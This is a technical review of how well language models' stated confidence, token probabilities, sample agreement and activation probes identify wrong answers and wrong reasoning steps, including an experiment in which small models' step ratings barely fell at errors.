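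Agreement between samples can be measured from the model's text alone. The model solves the problem several times, and the confidence is the share of solutions that end in the most common answer. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) also uses a different prompt for each sample to elicit a different reasoning strategy, which should make the samples less likely to share an error merely from taking the same route. The estimate is imprecise when there are few samples. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, the share in ten samples has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Taking ten samples also requires generating ten full solutions.

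Agreement between samples is harder to measure for individual steps, because two solutions to the same problem rarely contain matching steps. A developer can resample a step several times from the same starting point, or check whether intermediate values from one solution appear in the others.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. A researcher trains it to distinguish activations for statements labelled true from those for statements labelled false. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation per step, but it requires open weights and labelled data, and a developer has to train a new one for every model.

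### Likely text and true text

A token probability estimates how likely the text is to come next, which can differ from how likely the statement is to be true. A true statement can have a low probability because the model could have worded it in many ways. For example, "The trip takes three hours" and "It takes three hours to get there" split the probability between them, even if the model's confidence in the fact is high.

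False text can also be very likely. After the error 7 × 8 = 54, for example, the tokens of the next step, 54 + 6 = 60, may all have probabilities close to 1. Widely repeated misconceptions are also likely, because the training data contains them. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and Hong, 2026) argues for reading activations instead of output probabilities mainly because of this mismatch between probability and truth.

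Reasoning makes the problem worse for final answers, because the reasoning has often already stated the answer before the model writes it. The answer's token probabilities then mostly measure how reliably the model copies its own conclusion. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning changes how reliable token likelihoods are in models that process both images and text, and makes these models overconfident.

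The other signals avoid some of these problems. Agreement counts different wordings of the same answer together, but it is also perfect when the model makes the same mistake in every sample. P(True) and written ratings come from prompting the model to judge correctness directly, though its judgement may be wrong.

### The dispute of 2023

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models on three sets of factual questions: trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with an expected calibration error (ECE) about 50% lower.

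The table shows their ECE. Each cell lists the values for the answer probability, a single stated rating, and the highest-rated of four stated guesses, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
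| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

A single rating more than halved the error only on trivia, and only for three of the five models. On science questions, it reduced the error slightly for the two GPT models and increased it for both Claude models. Asking for four guesses cut the error on these questions by at least 60% for every model except Claude 1, so a developer who asks for one number per step is using the weaker version of the method.

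Most of these models didn't return token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues compared the ratings with consistency-based confidence on short answers, measured as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. They attribute the poor calibration of this measure to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. They argue that a model trained this way learns to concentrate its probability on one answer instead of spreading it according to how often each would be right. In a separate comparison, they found that this training generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's token probabilities.

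Better calibration did not always bring better ranking. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the accuracy of the most confident answers, averaged over all cutoffs. On trivia, a single stated rating scored higher than sampling for GPT-3.5 (0.879 compared with 0.869) and Claude 2, but lower for GPT-4, Claude 1 (0.839 compared with 0.915) and Llama-2. Part of the difference may come from accuracy, because the sampling method also picks the most common of ten answers.

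In the same year, Xiong and colleagues concluded that stated confidence was overconfident, with most ratings near the top of the scale. The results of Tian and colleagues are compatible with this, because they showed that stated ratings often beat a poor alternative, not that the ratings were accurate. In their table, the ECE of single ratings was still high, between 0.196 and 0.440 on the science and misconception questions. Xiong and colleagues also included arithmetic and other reasoning tasks, whereas Tian and colleagues tested factual recall. The two groups' ECE values may not be strictly comparable, since Tian and colleagues describe theirs as an average "(squared)" error.

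Much of the error in stated ratings was systematic. When Tian and colleagues rescaled all of a model's ratings with one fitted parameter, the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-4's single ratings on science questions fell from 0.201 to 0.084. The same correction lowered the sampling method's ECE only from 0.219 to 0.165. Poor calibration before correction is therefore a weak reason to reject stated ratings if labelled data is available to correct them.

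### Reasoning models

The models in that dispute answered briefly, while current models reason at length first. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length. The six were built on four open models of about 32 billion parameters. Each model had to solve the question, consider how confident it was and choose one of ten confidence bands. Three of the reasoning models rarely considered their confidence on their own, so the researchers forced them to.

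The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. On trivia, the ECE was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.042 for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, although their accuracy was almost the same (71.8% and 72.7%). The ordinary model gave more than 80% of its answers confidence ratings in the bands around 85% and 95%. The reasoning model used more of the scale but still rarely went below 55%. The count of 33 may be slightly off because the published results for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

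Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models' exploring alternatives and backtracking. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on and dropped when they removed these behaviours from the text. Telling a model to reason about its confidence helped only a little.

The gains in discrimination matter more for flagging, but they were smaller. On the trivia questions, AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.782 for the same pair of models. On difficult graduate-level questions outside mathematics, the reasoning models' AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.59, so a cutoff does little better than picking answers to flag at random.

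Mei and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in the same year. The four reasoning models they tested typically gave ratings above 85%, even for wrong answers. They also varied how long o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason. On graduate-level science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On obscure factual questions, where more reasoning can't supply a missing fact, accuracy rose a little, and the ECE rose more than accuracy did. On questions the models got wrong at every level of effort, going from low to high effort raised the calibration error by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

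These results are consistent with those of Yoon and colleagues, who compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. A reasoning model can state its confidence better than an ordinary model and still become more confident in a mistake the longer it works on it. This growing confidence is the more worrying effect for someone flagging steps, because the model can become surer of a wrong step as it builds a long solution on it.

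The largest comparison so far is less favourable to stated ratings. For *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 solutions from six open reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The test questions covered mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.279 and an AUROC of 0.603. A classifier that used only statistics of the token logits had an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.639. A separate text model that read the whole solution had the best AUROC, 0.672. A version of that model that also took into account how the solution was divided into chunks had the best ECE, 0.148.

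The ECE comparison is partly unfair to the stated ratings, because they were raw while all the alternatives were trained on answers labelled right or wrong. The difference in AUROC between stated ratings and logit statistics is harder to dismiss, but it is small. At the cutoff used in the main results, stated confidence identified 14% of wrong answers as wrong and the logit classifier identified 42%, which is the most relevant comparison for flagging. Stated ratings were so high that few wrong answers fell below the cutoff.

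Khanmohammadi and colleagues left out agreement between samples because it took too much compute on long solutions. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested it on three reasoning models and 17 tasks. With few or moderate numbers of samples, agreement separated right from wrong answers less well than stated confidence. With only two samples, combining the two signals raised AUROC by up to 12 points on average and beat either signal alone, even when that signal used many more samples. The gains were largest in mathematics.

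A likely reason is that the two signals fail in different ways. Two samples either agree or disagree, so agreement alone divides answers into only two groups. Ratings add distinctions within each group, while disagreement helps identify some of the answers that the model rated 95 by default.

### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

Few published figures show how closely the newest commercial models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. The main public source is Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and the leaderboard shows the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. It weights large gaps more heavily than the ECE does, and with the same bins it is never lower.

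Scale AI published the table's results for four OpenAI models in April 2025. The later results come from an encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which credits them to Scale AI and dates them to February 2026.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average stated confidence (%) | RMS calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 96 | 80 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 |
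| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | not given | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | not given | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | not given | 50 |

The improvement from o1 to o3 came mostly from lower ratings. Accuracy rose by 12 points, while average confidence fell by 38. The later models in the table answered more questions correctly than o3 but were less well calibrated.

On the current leaderboard, whose latest update note is from September 2026, the top model answers 54.8% of questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39. The second and third models have almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. Two models with similar accuracy can therefore give very different confidence ratings, and a cutoff that works for one may be useless for the other.

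These errors probably overstate the problem in everyday use. The benchmark's organizers accepted questions only if several leading models failed them, so the exam favours questions on which models are confidently wrong. The encyclopedia article also describes an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggesting that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, which would make a rightly confident model look overconfident. The leaderboard doesn't measure discrimination, so it can't show whether any of these models gives lower ratings to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

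### Signals for single steps

A step's confidence can be computed from the probabilities of its tokens, but the result depends heavily on how they are combined. For example, suppose a step has 20 tokens, five of them mathematical, and the model gave one digit a probability of 0.40 and every other token 0.99. The average over the whole step is 0.96, the average over the mathematical tokens is 0.87, the lowest value is 0.40, and the product of all 20 is 0.33. Averaging over the whole step nearly hides the doubtful digit because most of the tokens are words that would be easy to predict in any solution.

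*Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used such a score to decide when to switch from a small model to a larger one. The researchers averaged over mathematical tokens only for mathematics, and over all tokens for other tasks. They averaged the highest logit at each position instead of the probability. Logits keep information that probabilities lose. If two tokens have equal logits and all others have much lower ones, each of the two gets a probability of about 0.5, whether their logits are both 20 or both 5.

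The logit score was compared with entropy and with the highest probability on MATH500, with the same share of steps sent to the larger model each time. The logit score gave the highest accuracy overall, but the three did about equally well when only the least confident steps went to the larger model. A system that flags a small share of steps may therefore gain little from using logits. The comparison didn't test how much restricting the score to mathematical tokens helps.

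Lee and colleagues also compared their method with one in which the larger model writes a score for each step. With Gemma 3 models of 4 and 12 billion parameters, the logit method solved 85.8% of the MATH500 problems and the written-score method solved 79.8%. With Qwen models trained for mathematics, the gap was 2.2 points, and there was no gap on the AIME competition. This is one of the few comparisons of written and probability-based scores for steps, but it measures only the accuracy of final answers. The written scores also came from a different model than the one solving the problem. After the first step, a low logit score changed which model wrote the next step but did not replace the low-scoring step.

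Developers who have only API access have fewer scores to choose from. Si, Lee and Bastani (2026), in *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning*, used the same average logit for open models. For an API that returned only the five most likely tokens at each position, they used the lowest probability among the mathematical tokens. They passed the score to a small neural network together with the step's position, its length and other simple facts. This method reached 82.8% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 79.6% for the method of Lee and colleagues, and used less computation. The gain suggests that a step's score is more useful alongside its position and length than on its own, but it doesn't show that the confidence score itself was better, because the network was trained for the task.

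Razghandi, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *CER*, restricted the calculation further, to the number or name that each step produces. They multiplied the probabilities of its tokens and then averaged over the solution, giving later steps more weight:

confidence in the solution = Σ (j × c_j) / Σ j

Here c_j is the confidence in the result of step j. The researchers added up the confidences of solutions that reached the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. This improved accuracy on mathematics by up to 7.4% compared with baselines such as a simple majority vote. The average is less suitable for flagging because it can hide a weak step. Three steps at 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95 give 0.825, so a system that looks for errors should keep the separate values.

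### Uncertainty over a whole solution

Changes in uncertainty during a solution also help predict whether the final answer is right. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, computed entropy and two other measures at every token. They summarized each measure by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the solution, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They then used a simple classifier to predict correctness from these features.

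The five models tested had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics, AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. The first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of up to 0.801, although a short solution to a grade-school problem may not be much longer than that. On logic puzzles, AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the largest model to close to chance for two of the smaller ones (0.52 and 0.55). One of the measures requires a compute-heavy gradient calculation at every token, but classifiers that used only entropy or only the probability of the chosen token did almost as well, with an AUROC of up to 0.78.

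A system can use a profile of this kind to abandon a solution early, but the profile doesn't identify the faulty step. It may also partly measure length, since models tend to write more on hard problems and get more of them wrong. *U-Space* (2026) treats length as a specific challenge for evaluating such signals. Its method uses directions in the model's activations to map, token by token, where different kinds of uncertainty appear. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes another variation, which adds up the entropy of a second model, or a randomly perturbed one, as it processes the same solution.

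### Probes for true and false steps

Of these methods, probes come closest to measuring what a step rating is meant to measure, which is whether the step is true. Chen and colleagues built a dataset whose examples each contain a question, the steps so far, and a next step that is either true or false. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a small unit of the model that combines information from different tokens. The best heads, mostly in the middle layers, distinguished true from false steps with up to 85% accuracy. This is evidence that a model's activations can contain information about whether a step is true even when its output probabilities don't reflect it.

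The figure is less impressive for flagging than it sounds. It comes from the best of many heads, so some of it may be luck. If a probe were right about 85% of both true and false steps, and 5% of steps were false, only about 23% of its flags would be on false steps. Chen and colleagues then combined the best heads into one confidence score, but they tested its calibration on final answers, not on steps. The benchmark by Khanmohammadi and colleagues is another reason for caution, because the better methods based on hidden activations had an AUROC of about 0.65 for final answers, only slightly above the logit statistics.

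### Choosing a signal

No signal is clearly best for judging steps, and most of the evidence is about answers. With a closed model that returns only text, the practical choice is to ask for a written rating of each step, and to generate a second full solution when the final answer matters enough to justify the expense. If the API also returns token probabilities, software should store the lowest probability among each step's mathematical tokens next to the rating. Storing it adds almost no expense, and a few hundred labelled steps will be enough to tell which of the two ranks errors better. Probes and trained classifiers make sense for a team that runs one open model on many similar problems and can afford the labels.

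| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rating | Text only | One line per step, or one extra call | Flagging steps from closed models |
| Lowest or average token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | Finding doubtful numbers within a step |
| Average highest logit | Open weights | Almost none | Ranking steps to send to a stronger model |
| P(True) | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | One short call per item | A finer score when written ratings cluster |
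| Agreement between samples | Text only | Several full solutions | Final answers where mistakes are expensive |
| Agreement combined with ratings | Text only | One additional solution | Final answers on a moderate budget |
| Shape of entropy over the solution | Token probabilities, labelled answers | Training, then almost none | Abandoning a bad solution early |
| Probe on activations | Open weights, labelled steps | Training, then almost none | Checking many steps from one fixed model |

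## Testing whether step ratings fall where the reasoning goes wrong

A cutoff can find wrong steps only if the model rates them lower than correct ones. Good calibration on whole answers doesn't guarantee this, but a developer can test for it on individual steps.

### How to run the test

1. Collect solutions in which the model rated every step. Include several solutions per problem, and favour problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, because these supply both wrong and correct steps.

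2. Remove the ratings before anyone judges the steps. A judge that reads "99%" after a step may be less likely to call it wrong.

3. Have a process judge (a person or model that checks each step) find the first error in every solution. Tell the judge not to count a step that correctly uses an earlier wrong result. A reference solution helps, but the judge must also accept valid methods that differ from it.

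4. Audit the judge on solutions that people have already labelled, and check some of its verdicts on the new solutions by hand. Include solutions in which the judge found no error.

5. Compare the rating of each first error with the ratings of correct steps at the same position, preferably in solutions to the same problem.

The number of wrong steps limits how precisely the AUROC can be estimated. With 100 wrong steps and many more correct ones, uninformative ratings will usually give an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.56. With 400 wrong steps, the range narrows to 0.47 to 0.53.

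### Theron's experiment

Theron ran a test of this kind on the step and cumulative ratings of four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. Each model attempted 400 or 550 math problems eight times, for a total of 15,200 solutions. The problems came from GSM8K and the middle difficulty levels of MATH-500.

Theron discarded the 12% of solutions that broke the required format, then kept only problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts. This left 3,873 solutions. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, had the reference solution but not the ratings. It found an error in 2,017 solutions and none in 1,821. Theron excluded the other 35 because the verdict didn't fit the solution.

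To measure the judge's accuracy, Theron ran it on 200 solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked the first error. The judge picked the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and came within one step in 94. It found no error in 97 of 100 sound solutions. Theron then checked 30 of the experiment's own solutions by hand and agreed with the judge on 28 (93%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 98%). All 30 came from only two of the models and had wrong final answers, so this check didn't cover solutions in which the judge had found no error.

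The table shows the main results. A drop is a fall of at least 10 points in the cumulative rating from one step to the next.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with an error | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Average step rating at the first error (%) | 95.3 | 97.6 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| Average cumulative rating at the first error (%) | 95.1 | 97.2 | 99.2 | 99.9 |
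| Average cumulative rating in error-free solutions (%) | 95.5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Share of first errors with a drop (%) | 1.6 | 8.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Share of matched correct steps with a drop (%) | 1.4 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| AUROC of the step's position alone | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.706 |
| AUROC of the step rating within position | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.522 | 0.500 |
| AUROC of the cumulative rating within position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

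The ratings hardly changed when the reasoning went wrong. Theron paired each error with a correct step at the same position in another solution to the same problem, and the cumulative rating fell by at most 1.23 points more at the error than at the correct step. The difference was clearest for Llama, where drops were about twice as common at errors as at the matched correct steps, but flagging steps based on such drops would still miss more than 91% of Llama's first errors.

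A cutoff of 40 would have caught very few of these errors. Qwen's ratings at the first error averaged 4.7 points below 100. Any rating below 40 is more than 60 points below 100, so at most 7.8% of these ratings (4.7/60) can be that low. The same calculation gives upper limits of 4.0% for Llama, 1.2% for Mistral and 0.2% for Phi-4.

Mistakes by the judge are unlikely to explain the result. If ratings fell by 30 points at an error, and the judge picked the wrong step 15% of the time, the average measured fall would still be about 25 points. Theron also looked at the steps just before and after the one the judge picked, and their ratings were equally high.

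Theron also tested whether confidence recovers unusually fast after a drop at an error, which would hide the error from a system that checks only later ratings. Theron found no sign of such fast recovery after the 117 drops in the data, although most of them came from Llama.

### Why the position of a step misleads a careless test

In Theron's data, a program could beat every model's own ratings using only each step's position. Rating later steps as more likely to be wrong would give an AUROC of about 0.7.

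This happens because Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as wrong, since the solution was no longer on track. For example, suppose that five of ten five-step solutions contain no error, and the other five first go wrong at steps 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Errors are equally likely to begin at any step, but only one of the ten first steps counts as wrong, compared with five of the ten last steps. Ranking the steps by position alone, with later steps rated more likely to be wrong, then gives an AUROC of 0.69.

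A test that ignores a step's position would therefore give a good score to a model whose ratings fell by a point at every step. If ratings rise during a solution, the test would instead understate how well they respond to errors. In the matched comparison, Qwen's cumulative rating rose by 0.47 points at the first error but by 0.83 points at correct steps in the same position, so the rating at the error was slightly lower than it would otherwise have been.

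Counting only the first error as wrong, and leaving out the steps after it, reduces the problem without removing it. In the example, position alone would still have an AUROC of 0.56, or 0.70 if the test also left out the error-free solutions. Theron's remedy is to calculate AUROC separately for each step number k and then average the results, weighted by the number of steps n_k:

AUROC within position = Σ (n_k × AUROC_k) / Σ n_k

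This calculation still uses the labels that count every step after the first error as wrong. These labels are reasonable for cumulative ratings but are a poor test of step ratings, since a later step can follow correctly from a wrong value. The paired comparison avoids this problem by using only the first error, and it also shows almost no effect.

Calibration can also get worse at later steps. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, confidence was computed from token probabilities and compared with whether the final answer was correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.195 at the first step to 0.357 at the eighth. A developer who measures calibration mainly on early steps may therefore overestimate how well calibrated the later ones are.

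### Why the cumulative ratings did not follow the chain rule

The cumulative ratings stayed close to the step ratings. Under the prompt's definition, they would have fallen gradually as a solution got longer and sharply after an error. Copying the step rating as the cumulative rating could alone explain why Qwen's cumulative ratings were 9.2 points above the product of its step ratings. A model that writes 95 for both ratings at every step is already 9.3 points above the product at step 3, because 0.95³ is 0.857.

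The other three models gave cumulative ratings only 0.6 to 1.7 points above the product, but this doesn't show that they multiplied their step ratings. Those ratings were so close to 100 that their product was also close to 100. The prompt asked for the two ratings on adjacent lines, which may have made it easiest to repeat the same number. Asking for the cumulative rating alone would test this.

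Software can multiply the ratings instead, but with ratings this uniform, the product depends mostly on the number of steps. The product would look useful in a test that ignored position, for the reason given above.

### More favourable results for steps

Other researchers report better step-level results, but not from ratings that an untrained model writes about its own steps.

Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025) tested step ratings in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and had it write its confidence at the end of each step. The tasks were GSM8K with a calculator and CoQA, a set of conversations in which each "step" is the answer to one question about a text. GPT-5 labelled the steps. The researchers checked 100 samples from each dataset by hand and found more than 96% of the labels correct.

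In tests by Mavi and colleagues, the stated ratings had an AUROC of 0.546 on GSM8K and 0.624 on CoQA. They flagged a whole solution if any step looked bad, so these figures appear to measure how well the ratings detect a flawed solution, not how well they locate the error. On GSM8K, no cutoff caught more than 10% of the flawed solutions without flagging every solution. In 60 of 879 test cases, the model reached the right answer through wrong steps, and its step ratings caught none of these.

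The study's best results came from a second Llama model that the researchers trained on labelled steps to produce a score. Its AUROC was 0.907 on GSM8K and 0.952 on CoQA. It also caught 60% of the cases in which wrong steps led to a right answer. These results are good evidence for training a separate scorer, but not for asking the solving model for a confidence rating.

#### FineCE

Han and colleagues used a method called FineCE to train their models to estimate the chance of reaching a correct final answer. They cut solutions off partway, sampled 30 completions from each cutoff point, and used the share with correct final answers as the target confidence. The trained model states this estimate when prompted, but this rating is not a judgement of the latest step.

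AUROC, averaged over positions in the solution, was between 0.71 and 0.79 for three models on six datasets. On GSM8K, ratings after the first paragraph had an AUROC of 0.74 for Llama 2, 0.66 for Llama 3.1 and 0.67 for Qwen2.5. But FineCE's ratings of the question alone, before any reasoning, had a higher AUROC for Llama 3.1 (0.76) and Qwen2.5 (0.72), so much of the early signal may reflect how hard the question is. A rating that mainly reflects difficulty can predict failure well without dropping at the step where the reasoning first goes wrong.

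Han and colleagues also report that keeping only answers with a confidence above 0.8 raised Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K by 39.5%. A filter like this raises accuracy by discarding answers, so its value depends on how many it discards. The training also made some models less accurate on GSM8K, which the paper's conclusions omit. Llama 3.1 fell from 72.8% to 61.7% and Qwen2.5 from 83.6% to 73.4%, while Llama 2 rose slightly, from 31.0% to 33.6%.

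#### Stepwise confidence attribution

A step can also get its score from other solutions to the same problem, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*. The method needs only the text of the solutions and doesn't use a stated number at all. It samples 20 solutions and sets aside those with the correct final answer. In the simpler of two versions, software compares the step with every step in each correct solution, takes the best match in each, and averages:

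step score = average over correct solutions of the highest similarity to any step

If the best matches in three correct solutions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is their average, 0.6. The more elaborate version, GIBS, represents each solution as a graph of intermediate results. A small network learns from 2,000 such graphs which parts also tend to appear in correct solutions, and can then score a new solution without being given the right answer.

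GIBS had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.81 for three models on two mathematics datasets and MoreHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-4o labelled the steps. People also checked 50 wrong solutions from each of two models, and the error they identified was the lowest-scoring step in 30 of one model's solutions and 40 of the other's. On PRM800K, where people had labelled the steps, the best simple version had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.66 for GIBS.

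In a separate test on MoreHopQA, Liu and colleagues left out every step after the first error. GIBS scored 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.79 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.68 for Phi-4-reasoning. For Phi-4-reasoning, the entropy of the step's tokens did equally well and needed no extra samples or training. Liu and colleagues did not correct any of these figures for the step's position.

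The precision of GIBS's flags depends on how common wrong steps are. Among the 20% of steps with the lowest scores, only 15% to 22% were correct, but the published figures imply that about 30% to 60% of all steps in these tests were wrong. For Phi-4-reasoning on GSM8K, the figures imply that GIBS flagged 53% of wrong steps and 4.5% of correct ones. If only 5% of steps were wrong, the same rates would give a precision of about 38%.

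The scores helped models correct wrong answers to MoreHopQA questions. When Liu and colleagues asked a model to try again, showing it the low-scoring steps raised the success rate by up to 13.5% compared with telling it only that its answer was wrong. This comparison may overstate the value of the scores, because the request with step scores also included the model's earlier reasoning and an instruction to give a different answer. Both requests also relied on knowing that the first answer was wrong.

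#### Doubt in the wording

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "maybe", and a developer might hope to use such words instead of a numerical rating. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the wording of a step matches the model's internal confidence, using seven models and five datasets in mathematics, science, law and general reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how decisive each step sounded, and its scores for short texts correlated at 0.88 with human ratings.

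The researchers compared these scores with three measures of internal confidence. The rank correlation across steps was 0.45 for a measure based on token probabilities, 0.21 for one that also uses the model's hidden states, and 0.16 for agreement between the step and ten continuations sampled from the same point. Whether wording is "faithful" therefore depends heavily on the measure of internal confidence.

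Training a model to reason at length widened the gap between the decisiveness of its wording and its internal confidence. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while the hidden-state measure of its confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Prompting reasoning models to express their uncertainty faithfully had almost no effect. The study did not test whether hesitant steps were more often wrong, so its results don't show how well hesitation would work as a flag.

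The table shows which results use the model's own stated number and what each score was compared with.

| Study | What provides the score | Model's own stated number? | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theron | Ratings written after each step | Yes | Whether the solution is still on track | AUROC 0.50–0.56 within position |
| Mavi and colleagues | Rating written after each step | Yes | Whether there is an error | AUROC 0.55 (GSM8K), 0.62 (CoQA) |
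| Mavi and colleagues | Separate trained scorer | No | Whether there is an error | AUROC 0.91 (GSM8K), 0.95 (CoQA) |
| Han and colleagues | Rating written by a trained model | Yes, after training | Whether the final answer is right | AUROC 0.71–0.79 |
| Liu and colleagues | GIBS, based on agreement with correct solutions | No | Whether the step is right | AUROC 0.58–0.81 |
| Gani and colleagues | Wording of the step | No | Internal confidence | Rank correlation 0.16–0.45 |

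### Three possible explanations

Theron suggests three reasons why the ratings failed to register errors, and the experiment can't decide between them.

One is that a model that has just written a step may be biased towards continuing as if the step were right. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) supports this only indirectly, because it measures corrections rather than ratings. Models often failed to correct errors presented as part of their own output, though they corrected the same errors in the user's message. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) gives the average rate of this "blind spot" as 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training.

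Another possibility is that the models are too weak to recognize the errors. Theron considers this less likely because Phi-4 is much better at mathematics than the other three and its ratings were no more informative. That is weak evidence, since Phi-4 wrote 100 so consistently that its ratings reveal little about its ability to check a step. The trained scorer in the study by Mavi and colleagues is stronger evidence, because it shows that an 11-billion-parameter model can learn to detect such errors, at least when it has labelled examples.

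The remaining explanation is that the model has some internal sign of doubt that its written ratings don't reflect. Mavi and colleagues trained a probe on the solving model's activations, which reached an AUROC of 0.750 on GSM8K, compared with 0.546 for the model's stated step ratings. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) likewise concludes that the signal already exists in the pretrained model and that training helps the model express it as stated confidence, although the paper studies confidence in final answers.

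Doubt expressed in a model's reasoning may not affect its confidence rating. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two 4-billion-parameter models that process images and text, measuring their confidence in the final answer just before and just after phrases such as "let me recheck". In the ordinary model, confidence changed by 0.02 or less in 78.5% of cases, and neither model showed a systematic fall. When the researchers hid the whole solution from the models, confidence went up. If step ratings behave the same way, they may mostly be habitual numbers that depend little on the step.

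The evidence for this last explanation seems the strongest, but more than one could be true. Theron also found that models react to a low rating inserted into their solution, so a rating can influence the reasoning even when it carries little information about that reasoning.

### The missing controls

Theron names three comparisons that would help separate these explanations. The same model could rate the same steps in a separate session, with the earlier ratings removed. If it then found the errors, commitment would be the likely cause. Software could also compute token probabilities for the same steps, to check for uncertainty that the written ratings missed. The third comparison is to run the same test on larger or reasoning-trained models.

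Other experiments partly address these gaps, with mixed results. Mavi and colleagues asked a Llama model of the same size to judge the steps in separate calls. Its AUROC was higher than the solving model's on GSM8K (0.676 compared with 0.546) but not on CoQA (0.613 compared with 0.624). The solving model had also had extra training on the tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging the steps separately.

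Liu and colleagues measured P(True) for each step in a separate query. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.53, while token entropy's ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. Two of the three models had reasoning training. Using a separate query, token probabilities or a model with reasoning training therefore doesn't guarantee a useful signal. But the models had to write their solutions as structured Python objects, which may have affected these scores, and none of them wrote a numerical rating.

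### How far the result applies

Theron's result is strong evidence against one design, in which a small open model rates each step of a mathematics solution as it writes. All four models date from 2024, and none was trained in long reasoning. The model could also sometimes solve each of the problems. Ratings might separate errors from correct steps better on a mix of very easy and very hard problems, but partly because they would reflect how hard each problem is, which doesn't help to find the wrong step within a solution.

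The result is much weaker evidence about current commercial models, other subjects, or the separate checking session recommended earlier. None of these experiments had a current commercial model rate its own steps. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models are better calibrated on final answers, which is a reason for some optimism, but a model can achieve this by recognizing hard questions without recognizing wrong steps.

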